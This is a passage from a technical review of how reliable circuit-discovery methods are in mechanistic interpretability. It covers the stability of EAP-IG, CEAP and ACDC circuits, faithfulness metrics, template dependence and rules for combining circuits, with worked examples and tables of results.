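Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in $K$ equal steps, $x^0, x^1, \dots, x^K$. Let $a^k$ be one of the numbers in an edge's signal at step $k$, and let $M$ be the metric, such as the logit difference. EAP-IG scores that number as

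$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

and CEAP scores it as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's signal, as if the signal changed by the same amount at every step. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the signal's actual change at that step. The edge's score is the sum of these products over all the numbers in its signal.

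The difference matters when the signal changes most at a point where the output is insensitive to it. Wu and colleagues construct an example with two edges that contribute separately to the output. With three steps, it looks like this:

| Step | Edge 1: gradient | Edge 1: change in signal | Edge 2: gradient | Edge 2: change in signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
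| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Edge 1 really changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and edge 2 changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG gives edge 2 the right score, but it gives edge 1 a total change of 5/3 times an average gradient of 2/3, which is 10/9. It therefore ranks edge 1 above edge 2, and a circuit with room for only one of them would contain the wrong one. (The published proof prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

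Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions like these, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. In a real model the edges feed into one another, so the theorem applies only approximately.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four subsets of 1,000. They ran CEAP and EAP-IG on every subset and compared each method's four circuits in all six pairs. They did this for a range of circuit sizes in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. They kept sentence templates separate because different templates can produce different circuits. Both methods used 200 steps, so the comparison doesn't depend on EAP-IG having too few. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. Wu and colleagues present the gain as curves and don't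 summarize it in one number.

CEAP was not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG. That makes the reason for CEAP's stability less certain, because the theorem concerns accurate ranking and an inaccurate score could still be stable. Wu and colleagues believe that EAP-IG behaves like a noisy version of CEAP, which is plausible because the error from assuming equal steps would vary between prompts. The test also used only four subsets. Each circuit belongs to three of the six pairs, so one unusual subset would lower half of the overlaps.

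### Changing the settings

More prompts reduce sampling noise, but a researcher must still choose an ablation and a scoring method. Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and tried seven settings on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, shown in the first row below. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and overlaps they report.

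| Scoring method | Combining prompts | Replacement signal | Edges | Shared with median circuit | Overlap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 100% | 19% |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 57% | 20% |
| Gradients at the two end points only | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 42% | 20% |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 42% | 20% |
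| EAP-IG | Sum | Average at each position | 33 | 14 | 30% | 41% |
| EAP-IG on internal activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 10% | 20% |
| EAP-IG | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 8.6% | 20% |

The lowest overlap, 0.086, comes from changing two settings at once. Changing only the replacement signal, from averages to corrupted prompts, gives a circuit of 16 edges that lies entirely inside the median circuit. The large difference appears when the researchers also combine the prompts by their median score instead of the sum. On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, the same change from sum to median left the circuit unchanged.

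The overlaps also depend on size. A circuit of 10 edges can't overlap with one of 28 by more than 36%, even if all 10 edges are shared. In an extreme case, for IOI in the base Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 448 edges and another gave one of 7. All seven edges were in the larger circuit, but the overlap was only 1.6%. When circuits differ in size, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that appear in the larger one is a useful second figure.

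All five circuits in the table that use corrupted prompts disagree with the model on the same 20% of prompts, although they have between 10 and 23 edges and some share few of them. The circuits may be equally good, or they may all contribute little, with most of the agreement coming from what the model can already do with every edge corrupted. Scoring an empty circuit would distinguish these cases, but the published tables don't include that score.

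Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings together on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. The settings changed which edges a circuit contained, but only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

Some settings have no bearing on the behaviour at all. ACDC visits the heads in each layer in numerical order, but the numbers are arbitrary labels. Chen and colleagues shuffled that order on IOI and kept the threshold fixed:

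| Replacement signal | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another input | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

With signals from another input, about half of a typical circuit survives every change of order. With zero ablation, only about 14% does.

Edge Pruning is sensitive to its training objective. Rewarding only the right answer, instead of using the KL objective, lowered the minimum overlap on IOI from 0.340 to 0.064. The resulting circuits were less repeatable, but they were also smaller (an average of 320 edges, compared with 499) and slightly more accurate (98.7%, compared with 97.0%).

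In the runs that rewarded only the right answer, the circuits together covered 644 edges and had 35 in common. If the two least similar circuits had about 320 edges each, they shared about 38 and covered about 600 between them, so the other runs added only about 40 more. The search may settle on one of two solutions, or the other runs may mix parts of both. Telling which would require all the pairwise overlaps, not just the smallest.

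### Faithfulness scores are unstable too

The researcher also has to decide which circuits from the repeated searches are good enough to count, and the scores used to judge them are sensitive to small choices of method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders gave the first broad warning about this in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They found that a circuit's faithfulness depends on how the ablation is done, and that a circuit with a good average score can do very badly on individual prompts. A figure such as "87% faithful" is therefore hard to compare across papers unless the ablation method is the same.

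Wu and colleagues studied the second problem by measuring how far the normalised faithfulness score is from 1, where 0 is perfect. On one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, but larger circuits scored as badly as 80. Finding a separate circuit for each prompt didn't remove the problem, so averaging across different prompts can't be the main cause.

They trace the extreme values to the score's denominator, which is the model's effect (the change in the metric between the corrupted and the normal prompt). When that effect is close to zero, a small error becomes a huge ratio. Suppose the effects on two prompts are:

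| | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 97% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average of the two ratios | | | 299% |
| Ratio of the two totals | 3.6 | 3.9 | 108% |

Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of totals, which gives less weight to prompts where the model's effect is small. They found that the raw gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on the prompts with the worst normalised scores, which supports their view that this variation is mostly harmless. However, the ratio of totals lets errors in opposite directions cancel, and a circuit can score well even if it fails on every prompt where the effect is small. Reporting the share of prompts on which circuit and model agree would catch some of these failures.

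### Testing the selected edges or the whole components

When researchers say they tested a circuit, they may mean either edge-level or source-level evaluation. In edge-level evaluation, only the circuit's edges carry their normal signals. In source-level evaluation, every edge leaving a component carries its normal signal if the circuit contains at least one of those edges.

The second test is much more lenient. A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has 224 outgoing edges: 216 to the query, key and value inputs of later heads, seven to MLPs and one to the output. If a search selects one of these, source-level evaluation switches on the other 223 as well. A search could therefore select a few hundred edges and have its circuit evaluated with many thousands switched on.

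Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference in five Pythia models. The task was to copy a token from an earlier sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". When they tested the edges that ACDC had selected for all their input conditions, accuracy was 12–62% at the edge level and 51–99% at the source level. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where the same edges failed at the edge level but were almost perfect at the source level.

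The 85-point figure applies to this common core, not to ACDC's complete circuits. In the four larger models, the complete circuits already reached 88–96% accuracy at the edge level, so the more lenient source-level test could not raise their scores much. Source-level evaluation is most misleading for incomplete circuits, which are the ones a researcher needs the test to reject.

Source-level evaluation can also hide circuit degeneracy because it ignores which of a component's edges the search selected. Two circuits that connect the same components differently can therefore become identical in the test. Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B for IOI share most of their heads and MLPs but few edges. Studies that compare circuits by their edges should also use edge-level evaluation.

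### How to repeat a search

The researcher should choose the metric, the ablation and a pass mark before running any repeats, and compare only circuits that pass. Otherwise a failed search looks like an alternative circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits overlapped with ACDC circuits by only 28–36% in their three largest models. But the EAP-IG circuits in those models recovered just 2–15% of the model's accuracy, so the low overlap is not evidence for or against rival circuits.

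Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. Two circuits of 20 edges overlap by more than 0.8 if they share at least 18 edges. With EAP, EAP-IG or CEAP, 100 samples needn't take much compute. The researcher can store each edge's score on each prompt and recompute the averages for every new sample, then run the model again only to test the circuits.

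ACDC has no such shortcut. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to find 75 circuits, or about ten per circuit, and compute limited them to three samples per input condition. They calculate that two to five samples per condition are enough to detect the differences they found between conditions. Three repeats can show that a search is unstable, but they give only a rough idea of how many different circuits it might return.

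Researchers should check that a circuit performs better than chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit no better than random would do this only about 1% of the time. This is a weak test, though, because a random set of edges often contains few complete paths from input to output. A more demanding baseline would use random paths, as Shi and colleagues did when they tested circuits for unnecessary edges. Researchers should also score an empty circuit to see how much of the behaviour the replacement signals preserve on their own.

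Repeated searches are easier to interpret when only one thing changes at a time. Repeats under identical settings show how much variation to expect without any change in settings. In Pythia-1.4B, two ACDC circuits found with fresh samples of equally common tokens overlapped by 38.5% on average, while circuits found with tokens of different frequency overlapped by 36.6%. Nearly all of the difference between circuits therefore appears without any change in frequency, but the second figure alone could suggest that the model handles rare and common tokens with different circuits.

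**Testing only the edges that two circuits share** can show whether the circuits really differ. If the shared edges pass on their own, the remaining edges are unnecessary and the circuits don't really differ. If the shared edges fail but both full circuits pass, both circuits need something beyond the shared edges, and each supplies it with different edges. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' smallest model, the edges common to all conditions kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy. In the largest they kept only 14%, so most of the accuracy depended on edges that varied.

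Testing each circuit on the other samples helps show whether it has simply fitted the prompts that produced it. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran circuits on prompts from a different sample with tokens of the same frequency. Depending on the model, average accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its level on the original sample, so the circuits had not simply fitted their original prompts, even though their edges differed.

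Together, these checks separate several situations that all produce low overlap:

| What the repeats show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Overlap rises as the sample grows, and the edges that change have scores close to the cutoff | Sampling noise |
| The shared edges pass the test by themselves | Different padding around one circuit |
| Each circuit passes only on the prompts that produced it | A search that has fitted its sample |
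| Circuits form groups, with high overlap inside each group and low overlap between groups | Real alternatives |
| Two edges rarely appear together, and a circuit still passes when one replaces the other | Edges that can stand in for each other |

The first row needs care because noise and real alternatives often occur together. If two edges are equally useful and a circuit needs only one, a tiny change in the sample can decide which one the search keeps. With enough prompts, the search may return the edge with the slightly higher score every time, even though the other would still work. Swapping the two edges by hand tests directly whether either one works, and more repeats cannot replace that test.

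Groups of circuits can also be misleading. Méloux and colleagues found that the overlaps between circuits in GPT-2 small sometimes clustered around more than one value, as would happen if the search alternated between distinct circuits. They point out, however, that a few edges near the cutoff could produce the same pattern. The prompts might also fall into groups, so that each sample favours the circuit for its most common kind of sentence.

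## Testing a circuit on other phrasings and inputs

Repeating a search on similar prompts doesn't show how a circuit behaves on different kinds of prompts. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm for IOI that should work on any sentence with one repeated name, but they found and tested their circuit on 15 templates. Anyone using a circuit to predict or change a model's behaviour needs to know which other inputs it covers.

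### Unusual and worst-case prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the IOI circuit on prompts where the algorithm should fail. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" in the middle of the prompt, so both names occur twice and discarding the repeated names leaves no answer. In a second variant, "Mary" occurs three times.

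| Prompts | Logit difference of GPT-2 small | Logit difference of the circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model still ranks "Mary" above "John" on the new prompts, though by a smaller margin. The circuit's margin hardly changes, so it no longer matches the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this mismatch to the way researchers test the circuit. The circuit's only route from the prompt into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John". The test replaces the signals on every other route with averages, so these heads never receive the information that "Mary" is repeated too. Standard prompts repeat only "John", so the original tests couldn't reveal the problem.

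The new circuits found on the two variants contained all the original heads, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. They mainly added edges from the extra words, so the original circuit seems to have been incomplete rather than wrong.

A circuit can also fail on the kind of prompt used to find it. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) sampled a million pairs of normal and corrupted prompts and looked for the largest KL divergence between circuit and model. For the IOI and Python documentation circuits, the worst pairs were more than five standard deviations from the mean. A million draws from a normal distribution would have about a one in four chance of producing such a value, so this distance alone is not that extreme. The size of the standard deviation is more worrying, because it was large enough that the circuits must have fitted many ordinary prompts much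 worse than the average suggests. The greater-than circuit did best, with worst cases much closer to its average.

### Proofs over a whole range of inputs

Even a million samples can miss the worst case. A proof can rule it out if the inputs form a continuous range, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount in each pixel. Hadad and colleagues prove two kinds of statement about a circuit $C$ in a network $G$. In the first, the parts outside the circuit have fixed replacement values $\alpha$, and

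$$\| f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ in the range}$$

This guarantees that the outputs of the circuit and the network never differ by more than $\delta$, even on untested inputs. The second kind of statement fixes the input and covers every combination of replacement values that the parts outside the circuit could take when the network runs on any input in the range. A circuit that passes doesn't depend on a lucky choice of replacement values within that range.

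Suppose a network computes $x + 0.2\max(0, x-1)$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, and a circuit keeps only the first term. Tests at 0, 0.5 and 1 would show no difference between the two, but the missing term grows to 0.2 at $x = 2$. When tested over the whole range, the circuit passes if the tolerance $\delta$ is 0.25 and fails if it is 0.1.

Verification software can establish such limits without trying every input. It calculates upper and lower bounds for each neuron over the range, carries them forward through the layers, and splits the problem into smaller cases if the bounds are too loose. Hadad and colleagues attach a copy of the circuit to the network, give both the same input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs directly. Bounding each output separately would be too loose. In the example, the network's output lies between 0 and 2.2 and the circuit's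 between 0 and 2, which would allow a difference of 2.2. For the second kind of proof, the network receives a separate input, and its signals become the replacement values in the copy.

They ran this on small image networks from the verification literature. The parts were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the others. They compared a greedy search that tests only sampled inputs with the same search using proofs:

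| Images | Circuits from the sampling search that hold over the whole range | Average size, sampling search | Average size, search with proofs | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

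All the circuits from the search with proofs hold over the whole range, and they are only slightly larger than those from the sampling search. The search with proofs takes longer, while the sampling search took less than a second. Varying the replacement values gave a similar result. Only 38–58% of circuits found with zero ablation, and 33–63% of those found with mean ablation, stayed within the limit for every replacement value in the range.

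Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models, and none of their experiments used a language model. Text is also a problem because, while one image can change gradually into another, there are no prompts in between one about John and one about Mary, and rewording a sentence isn't a gradual change of that kind. A proof also doesn't make a circuit unique, since several circuits can match a network on every possible input.

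*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee about the search rather than the circuit's behaviour. It certifies that the search would return the same circuit if someone edited a limited number of examples in the dataset. The technique, deletion-based randomized smoothing, generally repeats a procedure on many random subsets of the data and takes a vote. Suppose each subset keeps 10% of the prompts, and an edge appears in 90% of the resulting circuits. Changing four prompts affects only the roughly 34% of subsets that contain at least one of them. The edge would therefore keep its majority, appearing in at least about 56% of circuits. *Certified Circuits* abstains on components when the vote is too close.

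The certified circuits were also smaller and generalised better to unfamiliar data. But the guarantee applies to one dataset and a limited number of edits, so it doesn't cover a new template.

### How an average hides several mechanisms

The usual way to cover many phrasings is to mix them in one dataset and average the edge scores. Suppose a dataset of 100 prompts contains three kinds, and the model uses one special edge for each kind:

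| Edge | Score on 60 prompts of kind A | Score on 35 prompts of kind B | Score on 5 prompts of kind C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Only for A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Only for B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only for C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |

A search that keeps the top four edges returns a circuit with the special edges for prompts of kinds A and B, although no prompt uses both. The search drops the edge for kind C and keeps one that hardly matters. If the scores add up, the circuit keeps 97% of the model's total effect, but only 47% on prompts of kind C.

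Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that this happens in real models by mixing tasks on purpose. One of their mixtures combined addition ("10 + 50 =") with entity binding, in which a model reads that the key is in box D and the rose in box C and must then name the contents of a box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges:

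| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. The edges of the mixture circuit suggest that the model does not use a single mechanism for both tasks: 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixture circuit's faithfulness scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism.

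Because all three circuits are the same size, these percentages also mean that the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on addition. Either the other 57% are unnecessary for that score, or edges chosen for entity binding can replace them.

### A separate circuit for each prompt

Wu and colleagues avoided averaging by finding a circuit for each prompt. They scored the edges of GPT-2 small with CEAP on 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in different templates, and chose a circuit size at which the average faithfulness was within 0.2 of the ideal value. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

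The agreement task has more than six templates, but they fall into only two groups. Many templates must therefore share circuits, so a researcher may not need a new circuit for each one.

Low overlap also doesn't prove that the model needs different circuits for the two groups, since the search may have picked different circuits when either would work for both. Wu and colleagues describe a single case that suggests a real difference. When they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

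Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked more closely at what changes between prompts. Their method, ACC++, traces why each attention head attends where it does. A head's attention score for looking from position $d$ to position $s$ is

$$x_d^\top \, \Omega \, x_s$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $\Omega$ is a matrix built from the head's weights. They split $\Omega$ into separate directions, and treat each earlier component's contribution along one direction as a possible signal to the head. They rank these signals by their effect on the head's attention and remove the strongest until the head stops attending to position $s$. The signals they removed become edges of the circuit, and they then trace the components that sent them in the same way. This takes one run of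 the model and no corrupted prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits split cleanly into one group for ABBA prompts and another for BABA prompts, with no clear grouping by wording within either. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that prompts with similar circuits in one model will also have similar circuits in another.

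The name mover head 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 small clusters, but the signals it receives at the final token differ so much that their cosine similarity is negative. In BABA prompts, the correct name comes second. Four heads mark it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. In ABBA prompts, the correct name comes first, so this mark can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A circuit drawn as a list of heads would not show this difference.

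The descriptions come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed their test for having a meaningful description. ACC++ also doesn't explain how an MLP produces a signal, and it has its own degeneracy problem. If a head attends whenever it receives at least five of ten equal signals, the method lists six and omits four that are just as useful. Such arbitrary choices could exaggerate the distance between some circuits, but they don't easily explain why the circuits split so cleanly by name order.

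Franco and colleagues also traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Many components were the same in all four languages, but some signals were specific to one. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance (distance in the languages' family tree). However, this correlation is based on only six pairs of languages, which aren't independent because each language appears in three of them.

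### Trying one circuit on another variant

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit for one variant of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity (such as three people instead of two in IOI) or the subject matter. For each pair of variants, they found a circuit on each and ran it on the other's prompts. They counted a failure when the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from noise in the test prompts.

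| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The counts combine results from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

If only one of two circuits works on the other's inputs, that is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A circuit for adding three numbers may contain every step needed to add two, plus one that the two-number circuit lacks. In one example from Llama, the circuit for longer sums worked on both lengths, but the circuit for shorter sums worked only on shorter sums. The strongest evidence that the model handles two variants differently comes from the seven pairs out of 136 (5%) in which neither circuit worked on the other's inputs.

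Even these seven need a further check. Rai and colleagues' noise estimate accounts for variation across test prompts but not between repeated searches. If a model has many circuits for variant A, the search may return one that fails on variant B when another would have worked. A researcher could repeat the search on A and test every resulting circuit on B. If they all fail, the original failure is unlikely to be due to which circuit the search happened to return.

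The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they would work on each other's prompts. Median overlap was 54% for pairs in which both circuits did, 55% for pairs in which only one did and 45% for pairs in which neither did. Overlap was more informative within a single series of variants. In Qwen's entity binding prompts, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 60–76%, while those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 41%. The circuit for the first position scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The circuits appear to change gradually along the list rather than switch between two mechanisms.

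### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first and finding a circuit for each group. Their version of the grouping step has four stages:

1. Score every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these long lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.

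On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits found from these groups did well on their own task and almost always scored near zero on the other. As a control, Rai and colleagues split the prompts at random. The resulting circuits worked on both tasks, as expected if each one combined the two mechanisms.

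The method is less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, it put at least 87% of prompts into groups dominated by one variant. Five of the seven pairs then showed at least some matching difference in which prompts each circuit could handle, compared with two for random splits. With so few pairs, the gap between five and two could be chance. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random splitting. The automatic choice also produced too many groups, so Rai and colleagues had to set the number of groups to the number of variants, which a researcher with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know.

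The groups are therefore guesses about where mechanisms differ, and the researcher has to test them by running each group's circuit on the other groups.

### Consistent circuits that aren't specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report a result that at first seems to contradict all this. They found that a model uses much the same components for different examples of a task. They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example $i$, they took the top 10% of components as its circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the components that appear in at least half of these, and consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to it:

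$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They also asked whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They measured how much accuracy on the task dropped after zeroing its own circuit, then subtracted the average drop on the same task from zeroing each of the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that the other circuits are, on average, about as important to the task as its own. They did all this with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with another way of tracing importance backwards through the layers.

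| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but not specific, and circuits of neurons are the reverse. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from the model's signals. In the one model where they tried them, the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

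Much of the first result comes from MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLPs, and a circuit with 10% of the components has 23. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components in EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. Any two sets of 23 MLPs out of 26 must share at least 20, whatever the examples or tasks. High consistency and low specificity are then almost inevitable, and neither is much evidence of how the model does a particular task. Addition was an exception in a further test. Deleting only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

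Li and Subramani compared components rather than connections, so these results are compatible with circuits that depend on the template. A model could use the same MLPs for every template but connect them differently. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits share most of their nodes but few of their edges, and Franco and colleagues found the same head receiving different signals.

Low reuse among neurons is also ambiguous. If a task had three equally common templates, each with its own perfectly consistent set of neurons, no neuron would appear in more than a third of the circuits. The task's circuit would be empty and reuse would be 0%, despite the consistency within each template. Measuring reuse within each template would distinguish this case from one where the neurons vary even within a template.

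### Stable circuits and generalisation

If a model uses different circuits for different inputs, it may have learned several narrow procedures instead of one general one. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested whether this is reflected in the model's performance. He scored every edge, without selecting a subset, by how much ablating it changes the model's performance on a subtask. He then compared subtasks by the rank correlation between their edge scores. A model is stable on a task if these correlations are high.

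For Gemma-2-2B, he divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number belonged to a different family from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't change the sum. The order also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

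The count of five families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 all the subtasks form a single family, and most of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. Rank correlation also gives every edge equal weight, including the many with hardly any effect, so noise in their scores could lower the correlation.

Sun's second test used logical expressions and the model phi-1.5. Adding brackets to an expression made only of "not", "True" and "False" doesn't change its value, but it changed the model's edge scores and reduced its accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also included "and", brackets could change the answer. The edge scores changed here too, but accuracy held up. Sun concludes that whether stability is good depends on the task. This is reasonable, but it means that researchers can use a stability score to find a fault only if they already know when the model should use the same procedure.

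The direction of cause is also uncertain. Using a different procedure for some inputs could make a model less accurate on them. But a model that fails on them for another reason would probably also have different edge scores, because its answers are less certain. Sun also found that asking two larger models to reason step by step made their circuits more stable on questions about sports. He points out that he split those questions at random, so this measures how much the scores vary between samples rather than between kinds of question.

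### Is the circuit too broad, or the task?

Researchers disagree about how to respond to template dependence. Franco and colleagues treat the circuit for a single prompt as a practical unit of study, and summarise each cluster by its most typical circuit. Rai and colleagues want circuits to describe mechanisms, and would group prompts by the computation the model performs on them.

Wu and colleagues go further. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited, and that for the same reason nobody can be sure what changing a known circuit will do on an unseen template. They attribute this partly to the models, reasoning that a person can do IOI with one rule for every phrasing, so a model that needs several rules has compressed the task badly. They also attribute it to how researchers define tasks, and suggest defining a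 task as the set of inputs that a model processes with the same circuit.

The first argument does not show that unlimited templates require unlimited circuits. Their own agreement prompts needed only two groups. If new templates nearly always fell into existing groups, a short list of circuits could cover most of the task. Someone could test this by sorting ten templates into groups and checking whether circuits from those groups work on another ten.

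A model with one circuit per task might be easier to control, but it isn't clear how to train one. Wu and colleagues examined models that Gao and colleagues had trained in 2025 to use very few non-zero weights. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may have been reusing their few remaining parts for everything. They also still had different circuits for different templates.

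Defining a task by its circuit is awkward because it gives every task a single circuit by definition. It also requires a rule for when two inputs use the same circuit, which is hard to state when circuits are degenerate. Comparing the circuits that a search returns is too strict, because the search could have returned others. Asking only whether some circuit works for both inputs is too lenient, because Rai and colleagues found a single circuit that works for both addition and entity binding.

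Circuit size could help show whether a model handles two templates in much the same way. Suppose each template needs about 400 edges to reach a given faithfulness. If 420 edges are enough for both, the model probably does. If both together need 780, it probably doesn't. Rai and colleagues can't tell this for their tasks from their mixed circuits, because they compared circuits at the same fixed share of edges instead of measuring how many edges each task and each mixture needed.

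## Combining the results of several runs and methods

When repeated searches return different circuits that all pass the same test, a researcher may want to merge them into one. Merging works well if the circuits differ because of noise, but if they are real alternatives, it can produce a circuit that doesn't work or hide that there was more than one.

### Rules for combining circuits

The simplest rules use only each circuit's list of edges. The intersection keeps the edges that appear in every circuit, the union keeps those in at least one, and a majority vote keeps those in more than half. Suppose a behaviour needs 100 particular edges. Each run has a 90% chance of finding each of them and a 5% chance of including each of 1,000 useless edges. The middle columns below show the average result for five independent runs, and the last column shows the result of applying the same rules to the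 252 minimal circuits in the ten-edge example.

| Rule | Needed edges kept, out of 100 | Useless edges kept, out of 1,000 | Result in the ten-edge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no combining | 90 | 50 | Five edges, which work |
| Intersection | 59 | 0 | No edges |
| Union | 100 | 226 | All ten edges |
| Majority vote | 99 | 1 | No edges |

Voting is the best rule for this kind of noise. But in the ten-edge example, the circuits are real alternatives and each edge appears in exactly half of them, so no edge has a majority. If a researcher drew three of those circuits at random, a vote would keep fewer than five edges about a quarter of the time, and the resulting circuit would fail even though all three originals work.

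The union can fail too. In the earlier three-edge example, either +2 edge alone matches the model's score of 2, but the two together score 4.

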